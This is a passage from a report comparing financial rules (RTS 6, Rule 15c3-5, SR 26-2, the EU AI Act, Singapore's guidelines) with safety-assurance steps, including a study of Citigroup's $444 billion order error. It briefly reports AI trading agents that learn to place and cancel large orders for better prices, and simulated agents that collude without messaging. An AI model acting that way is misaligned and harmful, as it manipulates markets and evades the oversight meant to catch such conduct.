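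These order limits, price limits and cancel functions are safety functions, although the rules don't call them that, and neither rule specifies how dependable they must be. The US rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed", with "appropriate" limits that the broker chooses. RTS 6 includes some numerical requirements, such as testing systems with twice the highest number of messages the firm handled in the past six months. That tests only capacity, so a limit checker could pass and still let bad orders through.

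The missing number could make a large difference. Suppose two brokers each receive 20 dangerous orders a year. If the first broker's checks miss one in 100, a dangerous order gets through about once every five years. If the second's miss one in 100,000, that happens about once every 5,000 years. Both firms could describe their controls in the same words, and both chief executives could sign the same certificate in good faith. RTS 6, which firms have had to follow since 2018, didn't fill this gap, which Bloomfield and Wetherilt noticed in 2012.

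When a pension fund sends orders through a broker, both rules usually apply to the broker rather than the fund. The broker sets its limits partly to protect itself. An order ten times what the fund's managers wanted may still be well within the broker's credit limit for the fund.

### What the industry thinks of its controls

The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body whose members include banks and investors, thinks existing controls can handle most AI in trading. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), based on discussions with its members, describes AI that mostly supplies forecasts to larger conventional systems. Separate limits on prices, order sizes and positions are applied to the AI's output before anything reaches the market. For complex models, FMSB prefers that firms monitor outputs and maintain independent controls rather than try to explain each decision. It currently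 sees no clear need for separate AI regulation.

This is good evidence of how practitioners see their own systems, and FMSB's argument for independent controls matches what safety engineers say about simple guards. But this account depends on two facts that may not last. FMSB wrote in February that generative AI was not understood to be used directly in trading, but Ren and colleagues report that some language-model agents already place orders. FMSB also relied on SR 11-7 as a framework that applied equally to AI. Two months later, the US guidance that replaced SR 11-7 left out generative and agentic AI.

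FMSB's case studies show problems that order limits don't prevent. In one, two bond dealers use AI agents that learn from their own trades. Both agents might withdraw from the market at the same moment. An agent might also mistake a price move it caused for a signal to trade more, or discover that it gets better prices by placing large orders and cancelling them. Each order could still be within its limits. FMSB therefore wants other controls that check for prohibited patterns. It concedes that so much autonomy would make it hard to judge, under existing rules, how to test the system or whether its controls are reasonably designed.

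FMSB is less persuasive on collusion. It considers the risk from two AI agents no different in principle from the risk from two human traders. But an investigator can look for messages between human traders, and the AI agents in simulations by Dou and colleagues colluded without exchanging any.

FMSB suggests some questions that a hazard analyst would recognise, such as what undesirable outcomes may occur and how much an error would matter to people outside the firm. Answering them is voluntary, but a firm that did so carefully would have much of what it needs for a hazard record.

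### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

A mistake at Citigroup's London business shows how layers of ordinary controls perform in practice. The PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK markets, described it in notices published in May 2024. On 2 May 2022, a trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for value, creating an order for $444 billion.

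| Stage | Amount | Share of the mistaken order |
|---|---|---|
| Order entered | $444 billion | 100% |
| Blocked by Citigroup's controls | $255 billion | 57% |
| Passed to a trading algorithm | $189 billion | 43% |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion | 0.3% |

The layers kept 99.7% of the mistaken order from reaching a buyer, but Citigroup still sold about 24 times as much as the trader had intended, and European share prices fell sharply for a short time. The blocks stopped $255 billion of the order, yet the part they let through was more than 3,000 times the intended size.

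The weakest layer was a pop-up window containing 711 warnings. The trader could see only the first 18 lines without scrolling and could dismiss the window without reading the rest. This layer relied on the person who had just made the error it was meant to catch, so it was hardly independent. Citigroup had no control that rejected the whole basket, and its real-time monitoring was too slow to escalate the alerts.

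After the blocks, the algorithm's slow pace limited the damage most, though nobody had designed it as a safeguard. The algorithm spread its sales over the day, so it had sold less than 1% of what it received when the trader cancelled. An algorithm built to finish quickly would have left much less time to cancel. A gate that compared the algorithm's orders with the trader's instruction would have approved every one, because the algorithm followed the instruction correctly and the instruction itself was wrong.

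The regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in total. UK rules already required the relevant types of control, order limits and monitoring, but they didn't require Citigroup to work out how large an error could get through all the layers of control together. Someone who applied the guide word "more" to "the trader enters a quantity" might well have asked how large that error could be.

### Lending in the EU and AI in Singapore

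Of the rules considered here, the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring hazard analysis. The 2024 law treats AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except where its purpose is to detect fraud. (It has no such category for trading.) The developer of a credit-scoring system must:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse.
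2. Remove or reduce them through design where that is technically feasible, and add controls for the rest.
3. Test the system against measures and probability thresholds chosen beforehand.
4. Judge whether the risk that remains is acceptable.
5. Keep monitoring the system once people are using it.

An engineer from another industry would find this order familiar. The Act also requires human overseers who can stop the system and know that people tend to trust machines too much. Many lenders must assess such a system's effect on people's rights before first using it.

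The duties have two weaknesses as safety assurance. They don't list money among the things to protect, so it is unclear how far a developer must consider an applicant who loses a loan through a non-discriminatory error. Developers of credit-scoring systems also check their own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the system first.

The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, partly because the technical standards that developers would use weren't ready. A bank therefore can't rely on the original date.

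Singapore's approach is broader but less binding. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, covering generative AI and AI agents from the start. Firms would list their uses of AI and rate each one by its potential impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. They would then apply controls in proportion, from data checks and testing to human oversight and monitoring. Because the rating takes consequences into account, it is closer to hazard analysis than model validation is, but it doesn't identify the ways harm could happen. Such guidelines aren't law in Singapore, though how well a firm follows them can affect how the regulator views it.

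### Rules against assurance steps

The table compares the five finalized texts with the steps of safety assurance. For SR 26-2 and SS1/23, which aren't law, "required" means that regulators ask for the step.

| Assurance step | SR 26-2 (US) | Rule 15c3-5 (US) | RTS 6 (EU) | SS1/23 (UK) | AI Act, credit scoring (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the purpose and limits of use | Partly required | Absent | Partly required | Partly required | Required |
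| Search for hazards to everyone affected | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly required |
| Decide how much risk is tolerable | Partly required | Partly required | Partly required | Required | Required |
| Put limits between the system and its effects | Partly required | Required | Required | Partly required | Partly required |
| Set a failure rate for those limits | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
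| Have independent people check the evidence | Required | Partly required | Partly required | Required | Absent |
| Join the evidence in one safety argument | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly required |
| Keep checking after release | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Be able to stop the system at once | Absent | Absent | Required | Partly required | Required |

Some of these marks are matters of judgement. The trading rules list a few hazards, such as mistaken orders, which is useful even though they don't require firms to look for others. A firm also can't add up the columns, because the rules cover different activities. A US bank with a language-model agent that helps decide on loans might fall under none of the five.

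### The case for leaving rules flexible

Regulators have good reasons not to fill every gap with a detailed requirement. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) notes that US regulators have signalled that generative and agentic AI are moving too fast for definitive guidance, but adds that banks still have to face the risks. The AI Act illustrates the problem with detailed requirements, since the Commission proposed to delay the Act's credit-scoring duties before they had begun.

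Detailed rules can also waste effort on harmless uses. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter oversight of low-risk AI. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that new rules may be unnecessary if examiners can use the powers they have.

Another reason to let firms choose their own limits, which doesn't apply to reactors, is that they are then less likely to act in unison. If a regulator made every firm stop selling after the same 5% fall, they would all stop together.

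These arguments are strong against a regulator choosing the numbers, but much weaker against requiring each firm to choose its own and show the evidence. A broker could state that its order checks miss no more than one dangerous order in 1,000, and keep records of the 3,000 failure-free tests that support the figure. The requirement wouldn't mention any technology, so, like the goals that British nuclear regulators set, it wouldn't go out of date when the technology changed.

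Flexible rules also depend on examiners who can object to a poor answer. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, now have a set of questions and risk tiers for AI, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. Recent federal policies, however, have made it harder to criticise a bank. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap these policies because they could obstruct the oversight that AI risks call for, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. An examiner who finds that a bank doesn't know how often its AI controls fail can't cite SR 26-2 against it and would have to show that the practice is unsafe, unsound or illegal.
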